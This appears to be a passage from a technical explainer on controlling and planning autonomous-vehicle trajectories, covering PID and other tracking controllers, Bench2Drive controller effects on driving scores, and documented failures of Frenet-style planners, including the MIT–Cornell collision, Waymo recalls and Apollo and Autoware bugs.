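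u_k = K_p·e_k + K_i·Δt·(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_k) + K_d·(e_k − e_(k−1))/Δt

At 20 steps per second, Δt is 0.05 s. Some programs leave Δt out and include it in the gains instead, which then suit only one step rate.

The PID law contains no model of the car, so an engineer can use it without knowing the car's mass or engine power. The engineer still has to find gains that suit both.

### Holding speed on a slope

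Suppose a car is driving at exactly its planned 10 m/s when it reaches a 5% uphill slope, where gravity slows it by 0.49 m/s². The controller outputs the acceleration it requests from the engine. For simplicity, we assume that the engine delivers exactly this acceleration and that there is no drag.

With only a proportional term and K_p = 0.5 per second, the car loses speed until the term balances gravity, at 0.5·e = 0.49. The car therefore settles 0.98 m/s too slow, at about 9 m/s. Proportional control cannot remove this error, because at zero error it would command no acceleration and the car would slow down again. Doubling the gain halves the error but also doubles the response to noise in the speed measurement.

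An integral term removes the error because its sum keeps growing as long as the car is too slow. With K_i = 0.0625 per second squared, the error peaks at 0.72 m/s after 4 s and drops below 0.1 m/s after about 18 s. In the end the error is zero and the integral term alone supplies the 0.49 m/s². This K_i equals K_p²/4, the highest value at which the speed returns to 10 m/s without overshooting.

The accumulated speed error is also the distance the car has fallen behind its planned position. With this gain, that distance has to reach 7.8 m for the integral term to supply 0.49 m/s². The car makes up the distance only after the slope ends, when the leftover integral term pushes its speed above 10 m/s for a while.

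Whether the 7.8 m matters depends on the task. *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* (Hung, Rego and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trajectory tracking, where the vehicle has to be at particular points at particular times, from path following, where it has to stay on a path and keep to a speed profile. Path following can give smoother motion and work the actuators less, and it is enough on an empty road. But a car moving into a gap between two others has to get there at the right time, so its controller must also correct the position error along the road. Werling and colleagues' planner also leaves this correction to the controller.

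The derivative term resists changes in the error. With K_d = 0.5, the car initially slows at 0.33 m/s² instead of 0.49 m/s², as if it had 50% more inertia, but the final error stays the same. Many speed controllers omit the term because it amplifies noise. If noise changes the measured speed by 0.05 m/s from one step to the next, the difference formula gives an apparent acceleration of 1 m/s². A sudden change in the planned speed has a similar effect, which engineers avoid by applying the derivative only to the measured speed.

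A trajectory also contains the planned acceleration, which the controller can add directly to its output. This is called feedforward. The PID terms then only have to correct for effects the plan does not account for, such as the slope of the road.

### Windup

Engines and brakes have limits, and the integral term can cause a large overshoot when the controller's output reaches one. Suppose the same controller has to take a car from standstill to 20 m/s, but the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². The controller initially requests 10 m/s². The car reaches 20 m/s after 10 s, but by then the integral term has grown to 6.25 m/s². The controller therefore keeps requesting more than the engine can deliver for another 3.5 s, and the car's speed peaks at almost 29 m/s.

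This is called windup. The integral keeps growing while the throttle or brake is at its limit, even though a larger request has no effect. The simplest remedy is to stop adding to the integral while the limit is reached, which lowers the peak speed in the example to 20.5 m/s. Back-calculation instead reduces the integral in proportion to the gap between the requested and delivered acceleration. Engineers also cap the integral, discard old errors or reset it when the car stops. Without a reset, the integral can grow large while another program holds the car at a red light, making the car lurch forward when the brakes release.

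A good plan also helps the controller. The 20 m/s example starts with a sudden jump in target speed. A Frenet planner would instead raise the target gradually, within the car's acceleration limits.

### Why proportional steering oscillates

For steering, the error is the car's sideways offset from the path, and a positive offset must always mean the same side. In the strict mathematical definition of a Frenet frame, the sideways axis points towards the centre of the bend, so the offset changes sign where a left-hand bend turns into a right-hand one. Hung and colleagues add that this axis is undefined on a straight road. An axis that always points left, like the one in the previous section, avoids both problems.

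On a straight path, let e now be the offset to the left, θ the car's heading relative to the path, v its speed, L its wheelbase and δ the steering angle. For small angles, the bicycle model gives

- e' = v·θ
- θ' = (v/L)·δ

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

e'' = (v²/L)·δ

The steering angle therefore sets the sideways acceleration. Proportional control steers against the offset, δ = −K_p·e, so that

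e'' = −(v²·K_p/L)·e

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. For example, suppose a car with L = 2.8 m and K_p = 0.1 radians per metre is driving at 10 m/s, 0.5 m to the left of the path. The controller steers about 3 degrees to the right. After 0.8 s the car reaches the path with its wheels straight, but it is still moving sideways at 0.9 m/s, so it continues until it is 0.5 m to the right and then swings back. A full cycle takes 3.3 s. A higher gain makes the car oscillate faster but doesn't damp the oscillation.

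The derivative term supplies the missing friction. With δ = −K_p·e − K_d·e',

e'' + (v²·K_d/L)·e' + (v²·K_p/L)·e = 0

With K_d = 0.2 radians per m/s, the offset shrinks from 0.5 m to 5 cm in about 4.4 s and the car never crosses the path. Since e' equals v·θ, the controller can calculate the derivative from the car's heading instead of subtracting noisy position measurements.

With only proportional and derivative terms, a bend causes a steady error in the car's lateral position, just as a slope causes one in its speed. A bend with a radius of 50 m needs a steering angle of L/50, or 0.056 radians, and the car has to run 0.56 m wide of the path to produce that angle. An integral term would remove the error slowly and then have to unwind at the end of the bend. Feedforward works better because the planner already has the path's curvature, so the controller can add the matching steering angle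 immediately.

### Delay, and why gains must vary with speed

Real cars, and some simulated ones, respond to steering commands with a lag, which we have ignored so far. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the lags of the car used in Bench2Drive. Its steering takes 0.4 s to go from straight ahead to full lock, and about 7% of command changes take effect one control step late.

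A delay makes the controller correct an error that has since changed. The delay margin is the longest delay a loop tolerates before its oscillations start to grow. To find it, engineers look for the frequency ω at which the steering correction is exactly large enough to reproduce an oscillation at its original size:

(v²/L)·√(K_p² + K_d²·ω²) = ω²

At this frequency, ω, the derivative term makes the correction lead the offset by the angle φ = arctan(K_d·ω/K_p). A delay of τ seconds reduces this lead by ω·τ, so the delay margin, at which no lead remains, is φ/ω.

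At 10 m/s, with the gains from the example, ω is 7.2 radians per second and φ is 1.50 radians, which gives a delay margin of 0.21 s. The loop therefore stays stable with a delay of 0.1 s. At 30 m/s, ω is 64 radians per second and φ is 1.56 radians, so the margin is only 0.024 s and the same delay makes the loop unstable.

| Speed | Delay margin | Stable with a 0.1 s delay? | Share of a sideways drift corrected in 0.1 s |
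|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.71 s | Yes | 18% |
| 10 m/s | 0.21 s | Yes | 71% |
| 20 m/s | 0.054 s | No | 286% |
| 30 m/s | 0.024 s | No | 643% |

The last column shows why. At 30 m/s, a sideways drift of 0.1 m/s produces a corrective sideways acceleration of 6.4 m/s². By the time the controller responds to the result, 0.1 s later, the car's sideways speed has changed by 0.64 m/s, so it is drifting in the other direction at about 0.54 m/s. In reality, the tyres would soon start to slide.

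For these gains, the margin is roughly (π/2)·L/(v²·K_d), so tripling the speed cuts it to a ninth. This happens because the steering equation contains the factor v²/L, so the same steering angle produces nine times the sideways acceleration at three times the speed. Dividing both gains by nine at 30 m/s restores the loop that worked at 10 m/s, including its 0.21 s margin. Changing gains with speed is called gain scheduling. The gains need a cap at low speeds, because at 1 m/s the rule would give 10 radians of steering per metre of offset.

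Engineers often tune the gains by hand. They raise K_p until the car responds quickly enough, add K_d until it stops oscillating, and add just enough K_i to remove the remaining error. They may have to repeat this for different speeds and vehicles. *A Learning-Based Tune-Free Control Framework for Large Scale Autonomous Driving System Deployment* (2020) describes software that tunes up to 11 control parameters together, about 18 times faster than manual tuning. In simulation, the car also followed its trajectory more closely with the software's parameters than with hand-tuned ones, but the software's parameters had not yet been tested on the road.

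### What other tracking controllers add

Pure pursuit adds geometry. It picks a point on the path at a distance ℓ ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads there:

δ = arctan(2L·sin α/ℓ)

Here α is the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the point. This angle depends on both the car's offset and its heading, so pure pursuit gets the effect of a derivative term without a separate gain. For small errors on a straight road, the car overshoots the path by only about 4% of its initial offset, at any speed and for any ℓ. The delay margin is about 0.52·ℓ/v, or roughly half the time the car needs to reach the point. With a 0.1 s delay at 30 m/s, the point has to be at least 6 m ahead. But a distant point makes the car cut corners, so engineers often increase ℓ with speed rather than always keeping it large.

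The Stanley controller is named after the Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. It measures the offset e from the path at the front axle and sets the steering angle to the heading error plus arctan(k·e/v), where k is a gain and v is the speed. Dividing by v is a form of gain scheduling that makes small offsets shrink at the same rate at any speed. Because the controller does not look ahead, it follows corners closely but also reacts to every kink in the path.

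A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) calculates the gains from a model of the car and a cost function that weighs squared errors against squared steering. For the steering equation above, with a cost on offset and steering angle, it gives a proportional-derivative controller with K_d = √(2·K_p·L)/v. If K_p stays at 0.1, K_d falls from 0.075 at 10 m/s to 0.025 at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, these gains give the loop a delay margin of 0.13 s, so it tolerates the 0.1 s delay. This is partly luck, because LQR accounts for delay only if the engineer includes it in the model.

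Model predictive control, which the previous section described as a planning method, can also track a finished plan. It can start turning before a bend, respect steering and braking limits, and allow for a known delay. It takes much more computing time than PID, and it needs an accurate model of the car and a plan that is reliable over the whole horizon.

### The standard Bench2Drive controller

*Bench2Drive-Plan* ran every planner it tested through the benchmark's official PID controller with identical settings, which *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists:

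| | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| K_p, K_i, K_d | 0.75, 0.75, 0.3 | 5, 0.5, 1 |
| Input | Aim point about 4 m ahead | Desired speed minus current speed, capped at 0.25 m/s |
| Error window | 40 steps | 40 steps |
| Output limits | −1 to 1 | Throttle from 0 to 0.75 |

The controller reduces the trajectory to one aim point and one desired speed, the average planned speed over all the waypoints, so it discards most of the planned timing. Suppose the trajectory slows the car evenly from 5 m/s to a stop over 8 s, which is very gentle braking. The average planned speed is 2.5 m/s, half the current speed, so the controller starts braking as if the car were going far too fast.

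A separate rule applies the brakes when the desired speed is below 0.4 m/s or the car is more than 10% faster than desired. The throttle's proportional term reaches the 0.75 limit at an error of only 0.15 m/s (5 × 0.15 = 0.75). At a desired speed of 4 m/s, the car gets the maximum permitted throttle below 3.85 m/s and brakes above 4.4 m/s, so the speed controller works much like a thermostat. Above 5 m/s (18 km/h), it applies no throttle, regardless of the plan.

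The 40-step window limits windup because, at 20 steps per second, errors older than 2 s drop out of the integral. It also prevents the integral term from eliminating a constant error, which is the term's main benefit. When a car has been 0.1 m/s too slow for more than 2 s, every entry in the window is the same, so the integral term is a fixed multiple of the present error. Some error therefore remains on a long slope.

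The fixed aim point causes trouble at higher speeds. It is 0.8 s ahead at 5 m/s but only 0.4 s ahead at 10 m/s. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, noticed that their car oscillated during fast manoeuvres. They kept the 4 m aim point for speeds below 6.5 m/s and used a 10 m one at higher speeds, which they say made the steering smoother. An offset of 0.5 m corresponds to an angle of 7 degrees at 4 m but only 3 degrees at 10 m, so the controller steers less for the same offset at high speed, which is a simple form of gain scheduling. They presumably relaxed the 5 m/s throttle rule, since otherwise the car would rarely have gone fast enough to use the second aim point.

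Huang and colleagues' model scored 78.1, while VAD, the model it builds on, scored 42.4. They attribute the gain to their training method, but they did not report a run with the old aim point, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the controller.

### How much of a driving score is due to the controller?

Researchers often copy controller gains from one paper to the next with little retuning, even when a new neural network changes how the whole system behaves. In *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance*, Liang, Baldivieso and colleagues (2024) improved the driving of TCP, an end-to-end model, by retuning only its speed controller. The benefit was clearest in rain and at night, when the new gains made the car more assertive.

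The steering override described earlier has a much larger effect. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed it from the Bench2Drive controller, UniAD completed none of the ten test routes successfully. VAD was barely affected, so they concluded that scores obtained with the default controller are not comparable across models. They recommended publishing the score without the override next to the default one.

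Code that runs between the network and the controller can also affect how well the car drives. The model in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) predicts a path and rates seven possible speeds for safety. A simple rule then picks one of the safe speeds, and two PID controllers carry it out. In the version built on UniAD, picking the fastest safe speed instead of the middle one lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5, with no change to the network. In the version built on VAD, it made almost no difference.

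A learned controller may perform better than PID, but it can also leave the car stuck. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) compares a PID controller with learned control outputs in the same system. On 217 routes, the learned version scored 5.2 points higher, and vehicle collisions fell from 0.66 to 0.42 per route. The networks had different weights, so the controller may not explain the whole gain. In 26 of the learned version's 42 blocked routes, the brake output held the car still even though the planned trajectory required it to move. The released version therefore returns speed control to PID if this lasts 20 s, until the car reaches 2 m/s or 3 s have passed.

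The most detailed comparison is the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. They built on TF++, a widely used end-to-end model, and tested four combinations of planner and controller on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. They used the original planner and a second one of the same design that they trained together with DIVA, their learned controller.

| Planner | Controller | Driving score | Success rate | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Brake switches per minute |
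|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PID | 83.3 | 67.6% | 16.4 | 42.7 |
| Original | Predictive | 79.6 | 61.2% | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Jointly trained | PID | 83.8 | 67.1% | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Jointly trained | DIVA | 86.7 | 71.7% | 8.9 | 15.4 |

With PID, the two planners performed almost equally well, so nearly all the differences come from the controller. Replacing PID with DIVA raised the driving score by 2.9 points and roughly halved the jerk. Most of the gain came from 52 routes that the researchers had selected in advance for difficult steering and speed control. On those routes, PID scored 60.1 and DIVA 69.3 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 2 to 17 points). On the other 168 routes, the two controllers' scores differed by less than a point.

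These effects are large compared with the gaps between leading models. SimLingo and HiP-AD, the two best models in the comparison by *Bench2Drive-Plan*, are 1.7 points apart, and a better controller alone could reverse a ranking that close.

However, DIVA receives the network's internal representation of the scene as well as the plan, so it can react to hazards the plan does not account for. Its largest gain over PID was in emergency braking, where the success rate rose from 78% to 90%. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better decisions rather than better tracking.

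The predictive controller had a 38% success rate in overtaking, compared with 56% for PID, even though it drove more smoothly and used a detailed model of the car. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learned planner, which produces a new plan with every perception update. The far end of each plan is unreliable and can change between updates. The predictive controller tried to follow the full route over a 2-second horizon, including the unreliable part, while PID steered towards a nearby point and ignored the rest. On traffic-free routes with clean plans, the predictive controller had the highest driving score in most conditions. It would probably also suit a Frenet planner, whose trajectories are smooth and consistent over time, although Wang and colleagues did not test one.

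The jerk figures show how crudely PID controls speed. The TF++ controller switched between full throttle and full brake, and the car stopped and started repeatedly behind a braking vehicle, while DIVA stopped once in the same situation. The absolute values are a poor guide to real cars, because the simulated car can brake at 26.5 m/s² when its wheels lock, more than twice what is possible with ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

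Wang and colleagues also changed the simulated car without retuning the controllers. When they added a constant steering error, the car with plain PID left its lane and crashed in one of the test turns. An observer, which estimates such errors by comparing the car's motion with a model, detected the error within 0.25 s, so PID could keep the car on the path. When they added a delay instead, PID with the observer became much less accurate and much jerkier, while DIVA remained stable.

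PID had less trouble when the planner received new perception data less often. It still ran 20 times a second on the last plan, adjusted for the car's movement since then, and its driving score stayed close to the original. DIVA also coped well when it updated its commands 20 times a second, but its driving score collapsed when it held each command until the next perception update and those updates came five times a second.

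## When does Frenet planning fail?

A Frenet planner can produce a bad plan, which the tracking controller cannot correct. Frenet coordinates become ill-defined in tight bends, and the planner's grid of candidate trajectories can miss the only safe gap. Even when the grid contains good candidates, a wrong forecast or a badly chosen cost weight can give a dangerous trajectory the lowest cost.

### Tight bends

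The car's actual speed v depends on v_s, the rate at which s changes:

v = v_s·(1 − κd)/cos Δθ

This is the earlier speed formula with v·sin Δθ in place of v_d, where Δθ is the angle between the car's heading and the reference line.

Take a left-hand bend with a radius of 8 m, roughly that of a tight turn at a city junction, so that its curvature κ is 0.125 per metre. A car drives through it parallel to the reference line at 3 m/s:

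| Offset towards the inside | Radius of the car's path | Distance driven per metre of s | v_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 8 m | 1 m | 3 m/s |
| 3.5 m | 4.5 m | 0.56 m | 5.3 m/s |
| 7 m | 1 m | 0.125 m | 24 m/s |
| 8 m | 0 m | 0 m | undefined |

At 3.5 m, one lane further in, the coordinates still work but distort speeds. A planner that aims for a v_s of 3 m/s would drive at 1.7 m/s there, and at 4.3 m/s one lane further out. Calculating the speed cost from v instead of v_s removes this error.

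At 8 m, the car is at the centre of the bend and the coordinates fail completely. If the bend turns through 90 degrees, all 12.6 m of its reference line map to this one point. The formula gives a speed of zero for any v_s, so it cannot describe a moving car. Beyond 8 m, 1 − κd is negative, so a trajectory that advances along the reference line runs backwards on the road.

Werling and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that 1 − κd stays positive and that the car's heading stays within 90 degrees of the line. This is reasonable for a car in its own lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the offset is at most 1.75 m, so 1 − κd stays above 0.78 even in the bend with an 8 m radius. Sehn, Barfoot and Collier (2023), in *Off the Beaten Track*, say that most self-driving cars can safely ignore the problem, but small off-road robots on winding paths cannot.

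Racing cars are another exception because they use the full width of the track. *A Singularity Avoiding Track Model for Race Car Optimization* (Verulkar, Danaei and colleagues at General Motors, 2026) studies the Formula 1 circuit in Singapore, where some corners have a radius smaller than the width of the road. The lap-time optimiser did not converge with the centre line as the reference. It did converge when the only change was to use the line with the least total curvature that fits within the track. This line runs close to the inside edge in slow corners, so it bends less sharply and leaves little road on the inner side, where the coordinates fail.

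With this remedy, the reference line no longer follows the lane centre, so an ordinary road planner needs a separate target offset to stay in lane.

### Ambiguous positions

Planners also use Frenet coordinates for other road users, who may be well outside the lane. A pedestrian waiting on the street corner, at the centre of the bend with an 8 m radius, is equally far from every point on it. A 7 cm change in the measured position can move the nearest point from the start of the bend to its end, which changes s by 12.6 m. The planner could then predict a different position for the pedestrian every cycle. Checking for collisions in map coordinates avoids this.

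*An Efficient Generation Method based on Dynamic Curvature of the Reference Curve* (Sun, Ren et al., 2020) describes two similar problems with candidate trajectories. When a candidate cuts the inside of a sharp corner, its nearest point on the reference line can jump ahead, skipping part of the line. A check that the car is following the line may then fail. If the planner offsets a candidate inward by more than the bend's radius, the candidate runs backwards through the bend and can cross itself.

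In their repair, when several points on the line are equally near, the planner picks the one furthest along. When κd reaches 1 at a point on a candidate trajectory, the planner also converts that point to map coordinates and back. This gives the point a new position on the line, so the candidate skips the part of the bend that caused the problem.

The method represents the reference line by sample points, and the direction may change by no more than 10 degrees between consecutive points. In the 8 m bend, the points must therefore be at most 1.4 m apart. Sun and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated street.

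### Changes and kinks in the reference line

In the earlier lane-change example, the offset d jumps from 0 to −3.5 m when the planner switches to the new lane's centre line, although the car has not moved. The planner of Werling and colleagues converts the new plan's starting point, including its speed and acceleration, to the new line. The jump does little harm in this planner because the cost includes only the offset at the end of the trajectory.

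Other planners penalise the offset at every point. If the penalty is the square of the offset, it is 49 times as large at 3.5 m as at 0.5 m. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in their work on planning in map coordinates, explain that this term then outweighs all the others and the car moves sideways violently. They use a Huber loss instead, which grows with the square of the offset up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the penalty at 3.5 m is 13 times as large as at 0.5 m.

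Changing the reference line can also interrupt temporal consistency. If the old and new lines diverge, as at a motorway exit, the old plan is generally not a quintic in the new coordinates. The new candidates then do not include it, and the planner has to switch to a slightly different trajectory.

Kinks are a problem even if the planner keeps the same line. Suppose a map joins a straight directly to an arc with a radius of 8 m, and a car is driving 1 m to the inside with a v_s of 4 m/s. The plan requires the car's actual speed to drop instantly from 4 m/s to 3.5 m/s where the arc begins.

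Converting speeds between Frenet and map coordinates uses the reference line's curvature, and converting accelerations also uses the rate at which the curvature changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the line needs three continuous derivatives. One remedy is to smooth the line in advance, as Apollo does. The planner by Zhang and colleagues avoids the requirement because it works in map coordinates, where the line can be a chain of straight segments.

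### When every candidate fails

Every candidate in the grid may collide with something even though a safe trajectory exists. Suppose a car has to pass between a van and a bollard, and only offsets between 0.6 and 0.9 m are safe. A grid with offsets every 0.5 m contains 0.5 m and 1 m, which both lead to a collision, but a grid with offsets every 0.25 m contains 0.75 m, which is safe. The grid is certain to contain a safe offset only if its spacing is no larger than the width of the safe range, which is 0.3 m here.

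Halving the spacing of the offsets, speeds and durations multiplies the number of candidates by about eight. A grid of 150 becomes one of 1,200, which takes around 11 milliseconds to generate and evaluate, judging by the parallel C++ timings for FRENETIX. Halving the spacing again gives 9,600 candidates, which take around 80 milliseconds, or most of a 100-millisecond planning cycle. That time doesn't include the collision checks.

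A finer grid does not help if no single polynomial can produce the shape of the safe trajectory. Joining several polynomials can help, but with 150 options per segment, two segments give 22,500 combinations and three give about 3.4 million. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to planners that chain precomputed manoeuvres, because the number of manoeuvres needed grows exponentially in complex city traffic.

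Werling and colleagues do not say what the car should do when every candidate trajectory has been rejected. In that case, FRENETIX chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk. Other planners brake, or relax some of their conditions and search again. Any of these responses can itself cause an accident, as happened with two cars in 2007.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

During the DARPA Urban Challenge in November 2007, MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet collided at low speed. It was one of the first collisions between full-sized driverless vehicles. Both cars finished the race, and the two teams analysed the logs together. In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) found faults in both cars.

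Talos's planner built a tree of randomly sampled trajectories, while Skynet's searched a grid for a rough path and then smoothed it with an optimiser. Neither was a Frenet planner, but like one, both searched for a trajectory that met explicit conditions and needed a rule for when none existed.

Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had built the lane by joining map points with straight lines, which cut off much of the lane in the sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up part of what remained. The space was so narrow that small errors in the laser measurements repeatedly left the planner without a path, and the car braked each time. Then a false obstacle appeared for about two seconds, and Skynet treated the road as blocked and reversed one car length.

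When Skynet's planner failed again, it started to ignore small obstacles and then the lane boundaries. It still found no path, so Skynet waited. Meanwhile, Talos had come up from behind. A mapping bug had made Talos's lane 3 m too wide, so Talos drove around the vehicle queuing behind Skynet instead of stopping, and then started to pass Skynet on the left.

At that moment, a slight change in the measurements gave Skynet a path again, and it drove off. Its planner ignored Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet's software had drawn it. Talos's software classed objects as moving only above 3 m/s. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 m/s, so Talos's software classed it as stationary and did not predict its motion.

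Talos was now between Skynet on its right and its own lane boundary on the left. As Skynet advanced, the gap closed, and Talos's planner ran out of feasible trajectories 0.55 s before the impact. Its emergency rule was to brake as hard as permitted while keeping the steering from the last feasible plan, which turned right, towards Skynet.

Fletcher and colleagues concluded that avoiding a collision should take priority over staying in lane in an emergency. The road was one-way, so Talos had no oncoming traffic to avoid. They suggested that the emergency plan should heavily penalize crossing the lane boundary instead of forbidding it.

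The analysis describes both planners in unusual detail and gives Skynet's full cost function, but omits the values of its six weights. Without them, readers can follow how the crash happened but cannot calculate whether different weights would have prevented it.

### Wrong forecasts

The 2010 planner's forecast rests on the assumption that the car ahead will keep its present acceleration a. From a speed v₀, that car would cover this distance in time t:

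v₀·t + ½·a·t²

If the car ahead is driving at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², it will stop after 2.5 s and 12.5 m. The constant-acceleration formula predicts a position of only 8 m after 4 s, because the predicted speed has by then reached 6 m/s in reverse. The planner would therefore brake harder than necessary. Holding the predicted speed at zero once the car has stopped is a simple fix.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the car ahead is pulling away from a traffic light at 5 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s². The formula predicts that it will travel 24 m in the next 3 s. If its driver brakes at 4 m/s² after the first second, it travels only 12 m in total before stopping.

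A planner that runs ten times a second soon corrects such errors if perception quickly detects the change in acceleration. In a tight merge, though, the car may already be partly in the other lane by then.

Running the planner more often does not correct every error. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars. The report does not describe what the software predicted or how the planner used the prediction.

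### Badly weighted costs

A planner with perfect forecasts can still drive badly if it weights the lateral and longitudinal costs wrongly.

Suppose a car wants to drive at 15 m/s but comes up behind traffic moving at 10 m/s. It can slow down and stay in its lane, or keep its speed and move 3.5 m to the left to pass. Each manoeuvre takes 4 s. The weights inside the sideways cost are those from the earlier lane-change example, and missing the target speed has a weight of 0.2. The reference line stays in the original lane:

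| | Stay behind | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways cost | 4.0 | 17.1 |
| Cost along the road | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| Total with equal weights | **13.5** | 21.1 |
| Total with a sideways weight of 0.1 | 9.9 | **5.7** |

With equal weights, the car stays behind. It starts to pass once the sideways weight falls below about 0.42. The cost function does not include distance to other cars, so a pass that only just respects the safety margin gets the same score as one with plenty of room.

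The same switch caused what Werling and colleagues called "reckless driving" in their motorway simulation. They also warned that the behavioural layer must still make farsighted decisions, because the planner has a short horizon. Engineers can turn some costs into fixed limits to prevent such trade-offs, but each added limit makes it more likely that no candidate trajectory is left, as happened to Talos.

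Two Waymo recalls suggest that commercial systems also have trouble with priorities. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

- The pole was within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
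- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

The damage score may have worked like a cost weight that allowed a path into the pole, while a hard edge on the map would have kept the car away whatever the score. This is only a plausible reading, because the report does not explain how the score was calculated or used. It also does not say whether the planner was classical, learned or hybrid, and it lists the cause as "NR" (not reported). Waymo changed the software and the map for all 672 affected cars.

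The second recall, of 3,871 cars, concerned motorways. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In one series of events, seven cars passed between the cones that closed off a lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The new software gives construction zones a higher priority. This report does not describe the planner either, so it is unclear whether engineers had set the old priority by hand or the software had learned it from data.

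### Bugs in Apollo and Autoware

Researchers can examine open-source planners much more closely. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 in a simulator. It extracted the possible changes between driving situations from Apollo's code, combined them with the movements of one other vehicle, and used a genetic algorithm to search for dangerous variations. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes.

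In at least 407 of the 520 cases, the car got stuck or failed to complete its task without colliding, for example because it made an emergency stop. Stopping unnecessarily can be dangerous in traffic and makes a planner less useful as a fallback.

One cause was Apollo's rule for creating reference lines. To reach a destination in another lane, the planner needs a reference line for each lane it has to cross. It creates one only if the centres of adjacent lanes are at most 0.3 m further apart than the average width of the two lanes. In one test the lanes were 3.5 m wide, so the limit was 3.8 m, but the measured distance was 3.88 m. The planner therefore created no reference line for the next lane, could not change into it, and gave no warning that the lane change was impossible.

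Another cause was the handling of stop signs, which is unrelated to trajectories. Apollo stops the car at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the part of the software that handles stop signs can remove the wall. In some tests, the system calculated a new route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. It then classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again.

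The planner could also cause a collision by favouring comfort over safety. In one test, Apollo did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 m away. Full braking would have stopped the car in about 6.5 m, but the path optimiser prevented it from braking that hard in order to keep the ride comfortable. This type of collision occurred in only two tests.

The overall failure rate of 2.5% is a poor guide to how often the planner would fail in ordinary driving, because the search algorithm was designed to find failures. The tests also probably missed some bugs, since they included only one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction, and exercised 63% of the decisions in the planning code that Kim and colleagues measured.

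*Txt2Sce* (2025) reports that Autoware, another open-source driving system, can enter an infinite loop and fail to start if the car begins in the opposite lane, because the overall route and the local path do not match. Autoware also occasionally fails to start even when a valid path is available.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) showed how attackers could stop a car running Autoware by placing objects next to the road. The planner required 1.2 m of clearance from any obstacle. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 2.7 m lane has 0.35 m on each side, so the required clearance extends 0.85 m beyond the lane. Boxes outside the lane could therefore make the car stop permanently on a clear road. In one demonstration, the car had still not moved after about 30 minutes. Bins put out for collection could presumably have the same effect.

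Because the code is readable, engineers can often trace a failure to the exact line or parameter. Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 causes and saw no side effects in later tests. These four involved wrong parameter values or faulty conditions and accounted for 186 of the 520 cases. They did not try to fix causes that lay purely in the path optimisation, because changing it could make the planner fail in situations it already handled well.

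Path-planning optimisation code also needs frequent repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) counted 548 fixes to it in the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware. Each module has about 50 sub-modules, so it can be hard to predict how the rules will work together, even when every rule is readable.

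## Why are simple, readable components used as reference points in safety assessment?

Engineers could trace many of the failures in the previous section to a single rule or number. This is the main reason for using Frenet planners, PID controllers and simple driver models as reference points. People who disagree about a crash can check the same calculation, though this does not make the components safe.

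### What an investigator can read

Suppose a simulated car is driving along a country road at 20 m/s. A broken-down car sticks out into its lane from the right, and the lane to the left is empty. The self-driving car moves left but still hits the broken-down car. The planner's log contains these candidates for a 4-second sideways movement, with the cost weights from the earlier lane-change example:

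| End offset | Jerk cost | Time cost | Offset cost | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | Rejected: collision |
| 0.5 m | 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.27 | Rejected: inside safety margin |
| 1 m | 0.07 | 4.00 | 1.00 | **5.07** | Chosen |
| 1.5 m | 0.16 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 6.41 | Not checked |

Like FRENETIX, this planner checks candidates for collisions in order of increasing cost and stops at the first safe one, so it never checked the candidate in the last row.

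The log already rules out several explanations. The planner had the broken-down car's position, because it rejected two candidates that came too close. The grid contained a safe candidate, and the planner chose it. Other logs would have pointed elsewhere:

- If the planner had accepted the 0 m candidate, the obstacle was probably missing from its input or in the wrong place, and the investigator would look at perception.
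- If it had rejected every candidate, the grid may have been too coarse or the limits too strict.
- If the chosen candidate had passed the check only because the planner expected the other car to move away, the forecast was wrong.
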